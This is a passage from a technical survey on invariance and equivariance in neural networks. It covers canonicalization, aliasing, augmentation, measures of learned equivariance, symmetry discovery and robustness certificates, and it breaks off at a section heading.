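Sorting is a continuous way to put a list of numbers in canonical form, because changing every number by at most ε changes every entry of the sorted list by at most ε. Sorting points in the plane by their first coordinate is discontinuous. For example, the points (0, 0) and (0.001, 1) are already in sorted order. Moving the second point by 0.002, to (−0.001, 1), changes the sorted list to (−0.001, 1), (0, 0), so each entry moves by about 1.

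Dym and colleagues proved that, in two or more dimensions, no continuous rule can choose a pose (here, an order) for two or more unordered points. For two points in the plane, the rule has to choose which point comes first. If the choice is continuous and the pair turns slowly through 180° about its midpoint, the same point stays first throughout and ends where the other one started. But the unordered pair is now the same as at the start, so the rule also has to put the original first position first, which is a contradiction. The argument fails on a line because the points cannot change places without meeting.

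Dym and colleagues proved a similar result for rotations of ordered points in two or more dimensions, provided there are at least as many points as dimensions. In the plane, a natural rule is to rotate the cloud until its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. If that point is near the centre, moving it slightly, from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001), makes the rule turn the rest of the cloud by 90°.

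A classifier whose pose jumps between nearby inputs is still exactly invariant, but it may not be robust to small noise. Near a jump, the network f can receive two slightly different inputs in very different poses, so the smoothness of f no longer limits the change in the scores. For the same reason, a certificate for f on a ball around c(x) does not certify F on a ball around x. The jump changes the label only if f labels the two poses differently.

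Sanchez and colleagues measured how often jumps occur on QM-sym, a collection of symmetric molecules, by adding noise and counting the trials in which the pose moved by more than 0.1. They compared Lexican with principal component analysis (PCA), which aligns the axes with the directions of greatest spread, and with ASUN, an earlier method that first detects a molecule's symmetries.

| Size of the noise | PCA | ASUN | Lexican |
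|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 17.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 51.9% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| 10⁻² | 54.3% | 78.6% | 52.2% |

Lexican treats lengths as equal if they differ by less than a thousandth of the cloud's radius, so tiny noise rarely changes its choice of pose. Larger noise exceeds this tolerance and often changes the choice. These figures are for the pose, and a classifier's label would change less often. In the same tests, ASUN's implementation did not match its proof, giving rotated copies of a molecule clearly different poses in 43.8% of cases.

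### Averaging over a few poses

Averaging over several poses with continuously varying weights can remove the jumps. For reorderings, Dym and colleagues sort the points along several directions and run the network once for each. A direction's weight is proportional to the smallest gap between the points along it. As two points get close to swapping order, the gap and the weight shrink to zero, so the jump has no effect on the average.

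If no two points coincide, a weighted average over (n − 1)d sorting directions is enough to give a continuous result for n points in d dimensions. For 100 points in the plane, that means 198 evaluations. Without weights, the average is continuous only if it includes all 100! orders. In the experiment with MNIST digits as point clouds, sorting along one fixed axis gave 85.6% accuracy. Weighted averages over 25 random draws reached 88.4% and 88.7%, depending on how the directions were chosen, but a single draw gave about 75%.

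*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) chooses the pose that gives the highest network output. The best pose can switch from one to another only when both give equal outputs, so the highest output changes continuously even if the pose jumps. The method must search over poses for every input.

Jumps may also make learning harder. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between training and test error by the number of small balls needed to cover the inputs the network must handle. By this measure, a standard pose is never better than full averaging and never worse than ignoring the symmetry, and a badly discontinuous pose can be no better than ignoring it. These are upper bounds and may be loose, but the experiments gave the same ranking. On rotated MNIST, accuracy was 94.7% for an ordinary network,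 96.5% for one with a learned choice among four poses, and 97.3% for one averaged over the four quarter turns.

### Strides

Convolutional image networks are less exactly invariant in practice than in the proofs, even to shifts. Most save computation by keeping only every second output of some layers (a stride of 2). Keeping positions 1 and 3 of (1, 0, 1, 0) gives (1, 1), but keeping the same positions of its shift (0, 1, 0, 1) gives (0, 0), and no later layer can recover the discarded 1s.

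Ordinary max pooling also breaks equivariance to some shifts. Taking the maximum of each pair turns (0, 1, 1, 0) into (1, 1), but turns its shift (0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1). As Cohen and Welling explain, the result is equivariant only under the subgroup that maps the kept positions to one another, here the shifts by an even number of places. After five such steps, the result is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. Pooling over all four quarter turns at each position loses no equivariance, because it never drops some turns and keeps others.

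These failures are a form of aliasing. A grid can represent only waves with more than two samples per period, and finer waves falsely appear as coarser ones. Blurred downsampling therefore smooths the signal before dropping values. For example, averaging each pixel with its right-hand neighbour makes (1, 0, 1, 0) and its shift identical, so downsampling gives the same values for both.

A short blur weakens some of the waves that are too fine but does not remove them. Suppose the blur gives weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ to a pixel's left neighbour, the pixel itself and its right neighbour. After blurring and keeping every second value, the signal (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0) and its shift becomes (0.25, 0.25). The sums are now equal, whereas without the blur they were 1 and 0, but the maxima still differ. Blurring therefore makes a network less sensitive to shifts, but does not guarantee exact invariance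 to any shift the network was not already invariant to.

Apart from ties, adaptive sampling makes a network exactly invariant to all cyclic shifts by whole pixels. The layer computes both possible subsamples, from the odd and the even positions, and keeps the one with the larger Euclidean length (a tie means the lengths are equal). Shifting the input by one place only swaps the two subsamples, up to a shift of their entries, so the layer keeps the same values. For example, it keeps (1, 1) from both (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1).

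Choosing a subsample amounts to choosing a standard pose for the grid, and the choice can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. For example, the signal (0.6, 1, 0.8, 0) has the subsamples (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which both have Euclidean length 1. Arbitrarily small noise therefore determines which one the layer keeps, and the sum of the kept values is 1.4 for the first and 1 for the second.

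### Nonlinearities and interpolation

After a stride of 2, a one-pixel shift becomes a half-pixel shift on the coarser grid. Even an ideal blur does not make the next layers invariant to this half-pixel shift, because the nonlinear functions between layers create new high-frequency waves. For example, sampling a wave at four places might give (1, 0, −1, 0), and shifting it by half a pixel then gives about (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71). ReLU, the usual nonlinearity, replaces negative values with zero, so the outputs sum to 1 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second.

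Squaring the values instead gives a sum of 2 both times. Applying a polynomial of degree k to a wave multiplies its frequency by at most k, so squaring at most doubles it, and a sufficiently fine grid can represent the result. ReLU's sharp corner produces arbitrarily high frequencies, which no finite grid can represent.

Alias-free networks use this difference. They resample the signal on a finer grid, apply a polynomial, remove the waves too fine for the coarse grid, and then return to the coarse grid. This makes them invariant to cyclic shifts by any fraction of a pixel, up to rounding errors, as long as the image contains no waves too fine for its grid.

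The guarantee covers fractional shifts that move each Fourier component exactly, but common interpolation methods only approximate such shifts. For example, if a half-pixel shift averages neighbouring pixels, two half-pixel shifts turn (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) instead of the exact one-pixel shift, (0, 1, 0, 0). Rotating a filter by 45° also requires interpolation, so group convolution on a square grid is exact for quarter turns but only approximate for angles between them.

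### Image borders

All of these guarantees concern cyclic shifts, but when a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the image and a new one enters on the other side. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving a 224 × 224 window across a 256 × 256 photograph. They tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how many changed label under some shift of a given size.

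| Network | Accuracy | Label changes, 1 pixel | Label changes, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 2.7% | 12.3% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.7% | 1.3% | 10.1% |

ResNet50 is a standard convolutional network, DINOv2 is a large network trained on a huge image collection, and AFC is an alias-free network that never changes its label under cyclic shifts. AFC changed its label least often of the three unmodified networks, but its guarantee does not cover real camera movements, which bring in pixels that were not in the original image.

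Shifman and Weiss's own remedy, crop selection, also puts the image in a standard pose. A fixed rule scores every smaller window inside the image, and the network classifies only the window with the highest score. The rule need not find the object, as long as it picks the same window in the original and shifted images. If the scores are effectively random and each image contains m windows in a row, two images one pixel apart contain m + 1 different windows between them. The choice differs only if the best of these is at one of the two ends, which happens with probability 2/(m + 1). The method therefore limits how often a label can change, but it can rule out changes entirely only if the shifts are cyclic.

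### Constrained architecture, free weights

None of the three invariance proofs depends on the values of the weights, so a network built with one of these constructions is invariant before training and after every step of gradient descent.

Equivariance under a group restricts the pattern of a layer's weights. A general linear layer from four pixels to four outputs has 16 weights. Equivariance under cyclic shifts requires the weight from pixel j to output i to equal the weight from pixel j + 1 to output i + 1, with wrap-around. This leaves four free weights, which form the filter of a convolution. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) presents a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that extends this to other groups: a network is equivariant layer by layer exactly when its layers are convolutions over the group. Averaging and standard poses do not restrict the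 weights of f, because they act only on its inputs and outputs.

Training still has to select among the invariant functions, many of which are useless. Wang and colleagues report that equivariant layers also helped against attacks within a norm ball, but invariance alone does not guarantee robustness to such attacks. For example, a classifier could round the sum of a signal's pixels to the nearest hundredth and label the signal "on" if the hundredths digit is even and "off" if it is odd. This classifier is exactly invariant under every cyclic shift, but changing a single pixel by 0.01 reverses its label.

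## How much invariance training produces

A network without built-in symmetry can become nearly invariant if its training includes transformed images. Training can also target transformations that can't be built into a network exactly, such as rotations of up to 30°. But training doesn't guarantee invariance, so researchers have to measure how invariant the trained network is.

### Augmentation and penalties

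Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the training images with their labels unchanged. At each step, the algorithm takes an image x with label y, draws a random transformation g, and updates the parameters to lower the loss ℓ(f(g·x), y). This works with any network and any transformations one can compute, whether or not they form a group.

Each of these losses involves one output and its label, so augmentation brings outputs together only by making each of them correct. A penalty compares two outputs directly. In its simplest form, Yang and colleagues minimise the average of

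ℓ(f(x), y) + λ D(f(x′), f(x)),

where x′ is a transformed copy of x, D measures how much the two outputs differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One choice for D is the squared Euclidean distance between the scores. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities p and q that the network gives to the labels for x′ and x:

D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero only if p = q. Suppose a network gives a photograph the probabilities 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and gives a rotated copy 0.6 and 0.4. Both images get the label "cat", but the divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. The penalty therefore reduces differences in the probabilities even when the labels agree. A constant function has zero penalty, so the penalty is useful only alongside the ordinary loss.

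The copy x′ can be random. In a stronger version, the algorithm draws ten random copies and uses the one with the largest loss or penalty.

### Attacks with rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the landscape of spatial robustness*, attacked networks with small rotations and shifts. Yang and colleagues, who largely adopted their set-up, report that such attacks sharply reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks. Gradient-based searches work well in norm balls but miss many of the failures caused by rotations and shifts. A rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters, so an attacker can try a grid of values instead. Rotating an image cuts off its corners, but Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black margin that kept every pixel and found that the lost pixels did not explain the drop in accuracy.

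Yang and colleagues tried 775 transformations of each test image. They combined 31 rotations, up to 30° in either direction, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts of up to 3 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width. An image counted as correct only if the network labelled all 775 copies correctly. A grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, all 775 copies | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, all 775 copies |
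|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, standard training | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary network, random rotations and shifts | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary network, worst of ten copies | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Ordinary network, KL penalty on random copies | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Ordinary network, KL penalty and worst of ten | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
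| Quarter-turn network, standard training | 93.4% | 16.9% | 96.1% | 25.1% |
| Quarter-turn network, random rotations | 93.1% | 71.6% | 95.1% | 84.9% |

The CIFAR-10 network from standard training had a robust accuracy of 9.5%, even though that training already included random shifts and mirror images. A classifier that always gives the same label gets 10%, because the ten classes are equally frequent. Training with random rotations raised robust accuracy to 58.3%, and the KL penalty with a worst-of-ten search raised it to 77.5%. For about 13% of the test images, this last network still classified the unaltered image correctly but misclassified at least one transformed copy.

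The quarter-turn network uses group convolutions for shifts, quarter turns and mirror images. Its 16.9% under standard training is consistent with its guarantee, which covers rotations only in multiples of 90°. The attack uses rotations of at most 30°, and a network that is exactly invariant under quarter turns can still change its label at 10°.

With random rotations in training, the quarter-turn network reached 71.6%. The fairest comparison is with the ordinary network's 73.5%, because its 77.5% result also depended on the worst-of-ten search. The two-point difference is small, especially since Yang and colleagues chose λ using results on the attacked test images, which favours the penalty. The two networks also differ in depth, with 44 and 32 layers. The gap was wider on SVHN, at 90.7% against 84.9%.

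Networks that learn to adjust an image's pose had the same weakness as those with built-in quarter turns. A spatial transformer network predicts a transformation and applies it to the image before classifying it, but it does not necessarily bring all rotated copies to the same pose. On SVHN, it reached 36.7% with standard training and 79.3% when trained with random rotations.

The KL penalty with the worst-of-ten search lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.1% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN. SVHN's house numbers appear at various angles in the original photographs, and Yang and colleagues' theorems give reason to expect no loss of accuracy under that condition.

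### Measuring invariance separately from accuracy

Robust accuracy depends on correctness as well as invariance, so researchers also measure invariance directly.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, 2022) measured how fast a model's output changes at the start of a transformation. Let f be the model and R_t the rotation by an angle t. For an output that should stay the same, the Lie derivative of f at x is the derivative of f(R_t·x) with respect to t at t = 0. For an output that should move with the image, they first undo the rotation on the output, then take the derivative.

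For example, under rotation of the plane about the origin, the function u² + v² has a Lie derivative of zero at every point (u, v), because rotation preserves distance from the origin. The function u has the Lie derivative −v, which is −1 at (0, 1) but zero at (1, 0), even though u is not invariant under rotation.

If the Lie derivative is zero at every input, f is invariant under all rotations, because the rate of change of f(R_t·x) at any angle t is the Lie derivative at the rotated input R_t·x. This argument, like the closure lemma for small steps, needs its condition to hold at the rotated inputs as well as at x. Gruver and colleagues averaged the squared derivative over images from a data set, so their score measures sensitivity to small transformations of typical images and does not rule out failures elsewhere.

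One study measured the equivariance error of 410 pretrained image classifiers, all from 2022 or earlier, under shifts, rotations and shears. More accurate models generally had lower equivariance error. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly more shift-equivariant than vision transformers, whose design does not include shift equivariance. Two other measures, with shifts of up to 10 pixels, showed similar trends.

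Training and size often mattered more than architecture. Blurred downsampling lowered the equivariance error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, larger data sets or better training lowered it more. One of the better training recipes mixes different images, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, so the error of a whole network is a sum of contributions from its layers, each amplified or weakened by the layers after it. Downsampling and nonlinear functions produced much of the error in convolutional networks, while the first step, which divides the image into patches, produced the largest share in vision transformers. Gruver and colleagues attribute much of this error to aliasing. In a ResNet-50, the layers' shares were nearly the same for rotations as for shifts.

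Models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on images of tissue samples and retinas. These gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Learned equivariance can still be good enough for a particular task. After further training on MNIST digits rotated by every angle, a pretrained vision transformer had an error rate of 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's network, which is equivariant to quarter turns, and 0.68% for the best rotation-equivariant design in the comparison.

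### Where invariance appears in a network

Networks with built-in symmetry usually have equivariant layers followed by pooling. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) asks whether augmentation leads to the same arrangement. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten rotation-equivariant ones on randomly rotated MNIST digits, without the 9s. All twenty were more than 98% accurate on test digits.

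They then rotated test digits in steps of 45°. In the convolutional layers, they checked whether rotating the digit rotated each layer's output. Near the end of the network, they measured how far the outputs for the eight rotated copies lay from their average.

During training, the ordinary networks produced final features and label probabilities that were more invariant and closer to those of the equivariant networks, but the ordinary networks' convolutional layers did not become more equivariant. So augmentation produced invariance mainly in the last layers.

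An invariant function can have layers that are not invariant. For example, a first layer could output both the sum of the pixels and the value of the first pixel, and a second layer could keep only the sum. The main test assumed that rotating the image rotates each channel (the map that one filter produces) in the same way, so it could miss more complicated kinds of equivariance.

The final features also stayed fairly invariant on other image collections. They varied much less under rotation than those of untrained networks, and only a little more than those of the equivariant networks. The label probabilities gave the opposite ranking, with untrained networks the most invariant. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network hardly responds to its input, so rotation hardly changes its output. A good invariance score therefore means little unless the network also distinguishes images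 that should have different labels.

The training objective also mattered. Among four pretrained networks, SimCLR was the most invariant to mirroring. Its training brings the features of an image and its transformed copies together without using labels, much as an invariance penalty would. DINO, which also trains without labels but has no such term, was not clearly more invariant than the two networks trained with labels.

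### One-pixel shifts in CLIP and DINOv2

Much larger training sets did not remove sensitivity to small camera movements. In 2024, Shifman and Weiss tested their moving window on open-CLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images, and on DINOv2 and several convolutional networks. They compared a random one-pixel shift with the worst one-pixel shift.

They also examined the features that a network passes on to other programs. They used these features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 images of the same class, and checked whether the original and shifted photographs matched the same picture.

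| Network | Accuracy | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Nearest picture changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-CLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

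ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-L are smaller and larger versions of a modern convolutional network, and AFC is the alias-free network. Shifman and Weiss's figure of about 40% for leading models measures changes in the nearest picture, not the label. This test is strict, since a tiny change in the features is enough to change which picture is nearest when two are almost equally similar. Still, when the nearest picture changes, a program that searches for images by their features would return a different result.

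Apart from AFC, the more accurate networks generally changed their labels less often, which matches the trend Gruver and colleagues found. (Shifman and Weiss used a different kind of classifier on top of open-CLIP's features, so open-CLIP's accuracy is not strictly comparable.) AFC changed its label least often despite its modest accuracy, so architecture can still help where large data sets have not been enough.

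### A pose missing from one class

Augmentation trains the network on every class in every chosen pose. Low error on rotated images can mean that the network has learned the symmetry, or only that it has learned many rotated examples. These two explanations predict different results for a class the network was trained on in only some poses.

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this with MNIST digits rotated in steps of 45°. They removed all upright images of one digit, such as 5, from the training set, but kept 5s at the seven other angles and every other digit at all eight. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and repeated the test for each of the ten digits.

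All three types of network did about as well on new images in familiar poses as on the training set. They did much worse on the upright digits of the incomplete class, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. The networks did not learn from the nine complete classes that an upright image has the same label as its rotated copies.

Perin and Deny found that accuracy rose gradually with the number of rotation angles, without a sudden jump that would suggest a network had learned a general rule about rotation. When the steps between the rotations are small, an upright 5 missing from the training data lies close to 5s that are almost upright, so a network can classify it correctly by similarity alone.

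These were small networks on a simple task. For stronger models, Perin and Deny cite a 2025 comparison by Ollikka and colleagues in which people recognised objects in unusual poses better than leading image networks and most vision-language models did.

### Why the missing pose is hard

Perin and Deny explain the failure with the theory of infinitely wide networks. In that limit, training by gradient descent amounts to kernel regression, which predicts using a kernel k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. The network's design determines k. The prediction at x is Σ βⱼ k(x, xⱼ), where the sum runs over the training inputs xⱼ and the weights βⱼ make the predictions match every training label.

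The simplest case has two images from different classes, labelled +1 and −1, and N rotated copies of each. Arrange the 2N inputs in a ring so that the classes alternate, and let K be the matrix of their pairwise similarities. Assume the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many places apart they are on the ring.

Now leave out input i, and let p be the prediction there. Kernel regression on the other inputs gives weights β. If we set βᵢ = 0, then Kβ matches the list of labels y everywhere except at i, where it equals p. So

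Kβ = y − (yᵢ − p)eᵢ,

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by K⁻¹ and using βᵢ = 0 gives

yᵢ − p = (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

Because the similarities follow a ring pattern, each Fourier wave is an eigenvector of K, meaning that K only multiplies it by a number, its eigenvalue. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1, … form the fastest wave. If its eigenvalue is λ_N, then K⁻¹y = y/λ_N. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ all equal the average of 1/λ over all eigenvalues, so the size of the error is

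ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ).

The prediction p equals yᵢ(1 − ε), so the label is right when ε is below 1.

With two copies of each image, the ring has four inputs. Each input has similarity 1 to itself, c to the other copy in its class, and a to each input in the other class. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are 1 + 2a + c, 1 − c (twice), and, for the alternating wave, 1 − 2a + c.

| Similarity between classes, a | Similarity within a class, c | Error ε | Label of the missing input |
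|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.01 | wrong |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.21 | right |
| 0.5 | approaching 1 | approaching 0 | right |

The table shows Perin and Deny's two conditions. Generalisation succeeds if the classes are far enough apart (small a) or if the points of each orbit are close enough together (large c). Closeness here means similarity under the kernel, which can differ from similarity between pixels.

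In the last row, the kernel treats rotated copies as nearly identical, as happens with an exactly invariant design. For example, a convolutional network that averages over all positions gives every cyclic shift of an image the same features, so c = 1 and it generalises perfectly to a missing shift. It may still fail on a missing rotation.

Applying the formula to real digits requires further approximations, because two orbits of digits do not alternate evenly around a ring. Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to restore the pattern, and the formula still tracked the exact kernel error for most designs. With ten classes and 13 original digits in each, it qualitatively reproduced how a trained network's accuracy rose with the number of angles. It worked less well for convolutional networks that average over positions, which made surprisingly few errors on missing rotations. The theory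 also leaves out the fact that a finite network's kernel can change during training, so it does not prove that every ordinary network must fail.

### Ensembles trained on complete orbits

Even training a single network on complete orbits does not make it invariant on other inputs. Perin and Deny, citing Moskalev and colleagues (2023), note that networks trained on augmented data may lose their equivariance outside the training distribution.

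A linear score w·x on four pixels shows how this happens. Suppose it is trained on (1, 0, 1, 0) and its shift (0, 1, 0, 1), which form a complete orbit, with a target score of 2 for both. If the weights start at (1, 1.1, 0.9, 1), the two signals score 1.9 and 2.1. Gradient descent on the squared error changes w₁ and w₃ equally, and w₂ and w₄ equally, until both signals score 2. The final weights are (1.05, 1.05, 0.95, 0.95). The score is now invariant on the training orbit, but it is 1.05 on (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0.95 on its shift (0, 0, 1, 0).

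Suppose we train four copies, starting from these initial weights and their three cyclic shifts. The training set contains every shift of its signals, so shifting the starting weights shifts the final weights in the same way. The average of the four final weight vectors is (1, 1, 1, 1). The average score is therefore the sum of the pixels, which is invariant on every signal, including those outside the training set.

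*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves this for neural networks in general. The theorem concerns the average output over all random starting parameters and all random choices during training. It has three main conditions:

- Training applies group elements drawn uniformly from the whole group.
- The group also acts on the parameters, and this action leaves the distribution of starting parameters unchanged.
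- The action turns every layer that the design allows into another allowed layer.

Then the average output is exactly equivariant at every input and at every stage of training. The theorem holds for networks of finite width and for all finite groups, as well as for continuous groups such as rotations about a point. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved an earlier version for finite groups and infinitely wide networks.

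The proof follows the same steps as the four-pixel example. Transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the parameters the opposite way and then transforming the output. So with full augmentation, transforming the parameters doesn't change the training loss. Transforming the initial parameters then transforms the parameters that gradient descent reaches in the same way, so the distribution of parameters stays symmetric throughout training.

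A practical ensemble has finitely many members, so its invariance is only approximate. In one experiment, 1,000 small convolutional networks were trained on MNIST digits rotated by random quarter turns. The averaged network gave the same label to a mean of 3.97 of the four orientations of each MNIST test image, counting the original. The mean was 3.89 for greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, which look nothing like the training digits. With filters whose shape changes under a quarter turn, which violate the third condition, the means were 3.91 and 3.66.

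Averaging one network's outputs over the four rotations of an input gives exact invariance to quarter turns with only four evaluations. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining what augmentation does than for building an invariant classifier.

It also fits with the failure on missing poses. Without the upright 5s, the training data does not cover complete orbits, so the first condition fails and the average network need not be invariant. Gerken and Kessel's proof and Perin and Deny's formula use the same infinite-width limit, so the different outcomes come from the training data. Moskalev and colleagues' point is about individual networks, and the four-pixel example shows that these can all lack invariance on new inputs even when their average is invariant.

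### Finding the group from the data

Augmentation normally requires someone to choose the transformations. Methods for symmetry discovery try to learn them from the data instead.

In *LieAugmenter*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025) train a classifier together with the transformations that augment its data. They describe a continuous group by a few square matrices L₁, …, L_C, called generators. To draw a transformation, the program picks random numbers w₁, …, w_C from a fixed range and computes

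g = exp(w₁L₁ + … + w_C L_C),

where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … and I is the identity matrix. For example, the generator with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) gives all rotations of the plane, because exp(wL) is the rotation by the angle w.

Training adjusts the generators and the classifier together. One loss term measures errors on the original inputs, and another measures errors on transformed inputs, which keep their original labels. A transformation that turns 6s into 9s increases the second term, so training moves the generators away from it. The identity never increases this term, so a third term penalises transformations that barely change the input.

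Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that the group learned at the lowest possible loss contains only true symmetries of the task under ideal conditions, including unlimited data and a classifier that can represent the true function exactly. The learned group may still be too small, since a subgroup of the true symmetry group also causes no errors. If the learned group has the same dimension as the true group, and the true group is connected, the two are the same.

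The method cannot find reflections. Shrinking the numbers w to zero gives a continuous path from any transformation it samples to the identity, and no such path exists for a reflection.

Using labels is important because a transformation can preserve the distribution of images but change their correct labels. LieGAN, an earlier method, looks for transformations that leave the input distribution unchanged. If a dataset has equal numbers of 6s and 9s that are exact half turns of each other, a half turn preserves this distribution but makes every label wrong. Conversely, photographs of cars are mostly upright, so rotating them by 20° changes the distribution but not the correct labels.

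For finite groups, Soleymani and colleagues have a stronger guarantee under narrower assumptions. The user supplies a finite group G, and the true symmetry group H is an unknown subgroup containing at least a fraction κ of G's elements. The algorithm draws random elements of G and keeps those that pass a test for belonging to H. Each draw lies in H with probability at least κ, so finding an element of H takes about 1/κ draws or fewer on average. For example, if G consists of the eight symmetries of a square and H of the four rotations, half of the draws lie in H on average.

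With high probability, the algorithm recovers generators of H and returns a function that is exactly invariant under H. Its running time is polynomial in the number of samples, the dimension of the data, 1/κ and log |G|. The theorem applies to regression with a finite number of fixed features, so it does not cover deep networks. The algorithm can find only symmetries that the user included in G.

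## Proving that a label holds over a set of transformations

Yang and colleagues tested networks on 775 rotated and shifted copies of each image, but the angles were in steps of 2°, so the test doesn't show whether a network keeps its label at 7°. A certificate covers every member of the perturbation set, including those nobody has tested. Most certificates concern norm balls, and the methods for rotations, point clouds and texts reuse many of the same arguments.

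### Margins and Lipschitz constants

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′,

so moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most Lr. Let F(x) be the list of scores that a network computes, and let the margin M be the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the scores change by a list of amounts v, the lead of label A over label B changes by v_A − v_B, whose size is at most √2‖v‖ in the Euclidean norm. (The extreme case lowers A and raises B by the same amount.) The network therefore keeps its label under every change shorter than

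M / (√2 L).

If the scores are 3, 1.6 and 0.2 and L = 2, the margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is 0.495. Computing the margin takes a single run of the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the kind of guarantee that requires the least computation of any known.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing the network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, so practitioners use an upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that computes Wx + b, the constant is the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length. For ReLU it is 1.

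The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the original vector, which gives a true constant of 1. The certified radius is then a quarter of what it could be.

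The usual remedy is to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, for example by making its weight matrix W orthogonal, so that W preserves lengths. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first penalises departures from orthogonality during training, but this makes W only approximately orthogonal. The second keeps W within the set of orthogonal matrices as training updates it. The third computes W from unrestricted parameters by a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.

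A small Lipschitz constant is of little use without a large margin, so training also has to enlarge the margins. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 can alter its label. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. The method does not yet work well for transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

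### Interval bounds on two neurons

Another approach tracks a whole range of inputs through the network. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and outputs label A if the score h₁ − h₂ − 0.3 is positive. Interval bounds work layer by layer:

- x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
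- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and so does h₁.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3.
- The score is at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1.

This certifies label A on the whole max-norm ball of radius 0.1. The true minimum of the score is 0.3. The bound is lower because it combines the smallest h₁, which occurs only at x₁ = 0.4, with the largest h₂, which occurs only at x₁ = 0.6. If the score were h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, the bound would be −0.1 and would not certify label A, even though the true minimum would be 0.1.

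An exact method can find that minimum by considering each state of the undecided neuron h₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and both inputs are at least 0.4, so the score is at least 0.3. The number of cases can double with each undecided neuron, so fifty can give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Brau and colleagues note that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them, and current research focuses on methods that may fail to certify a robust input.

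Convex relaxation, which keeps some linear relations between neurons, usually gives tighter bounds than intervals. However, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that both approaches need too much time and memory to be feasible for complex networks or high-dimensional data.

### The randomized smoothing radius

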